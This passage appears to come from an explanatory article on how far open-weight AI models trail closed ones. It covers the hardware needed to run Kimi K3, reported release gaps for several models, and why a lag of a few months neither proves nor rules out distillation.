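For many people, the wait is longer than these averages suggest, because they can't run the best open-weight models. Tom's Hardware reports that the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 accelerators for serving it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Anyone can still pay a hosting company to run the larger models, but a criminal might prefer not to leave records with the company.

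A gap of only a few months between closed and open-weight models can arise without any copying. Suppose two companies each improve their models by 10 points a month, using published methods and similar chips, and one started three months after the other. The later company will always be three months behind, even if it never sees an answer from its rival's model. A short gap may still look like evidence of copying. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were secretly distilling American models, according to @IT.

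According to HeadTopics, at release Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind (in 2024), Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The two American models have the shortest and longest gaps, so the length of the gap doesn't distinguish companies the US government has accused from those it hasn't.

The gap can't rule out copying either. A company that distils each new closed model as soon as it appears would also follow a few months behind, since it needs time to collect answers, train its own model and test it. Investigators need other evidence to tell the two explanations apart, such as the closed developer's server logs or the accused company's training data.
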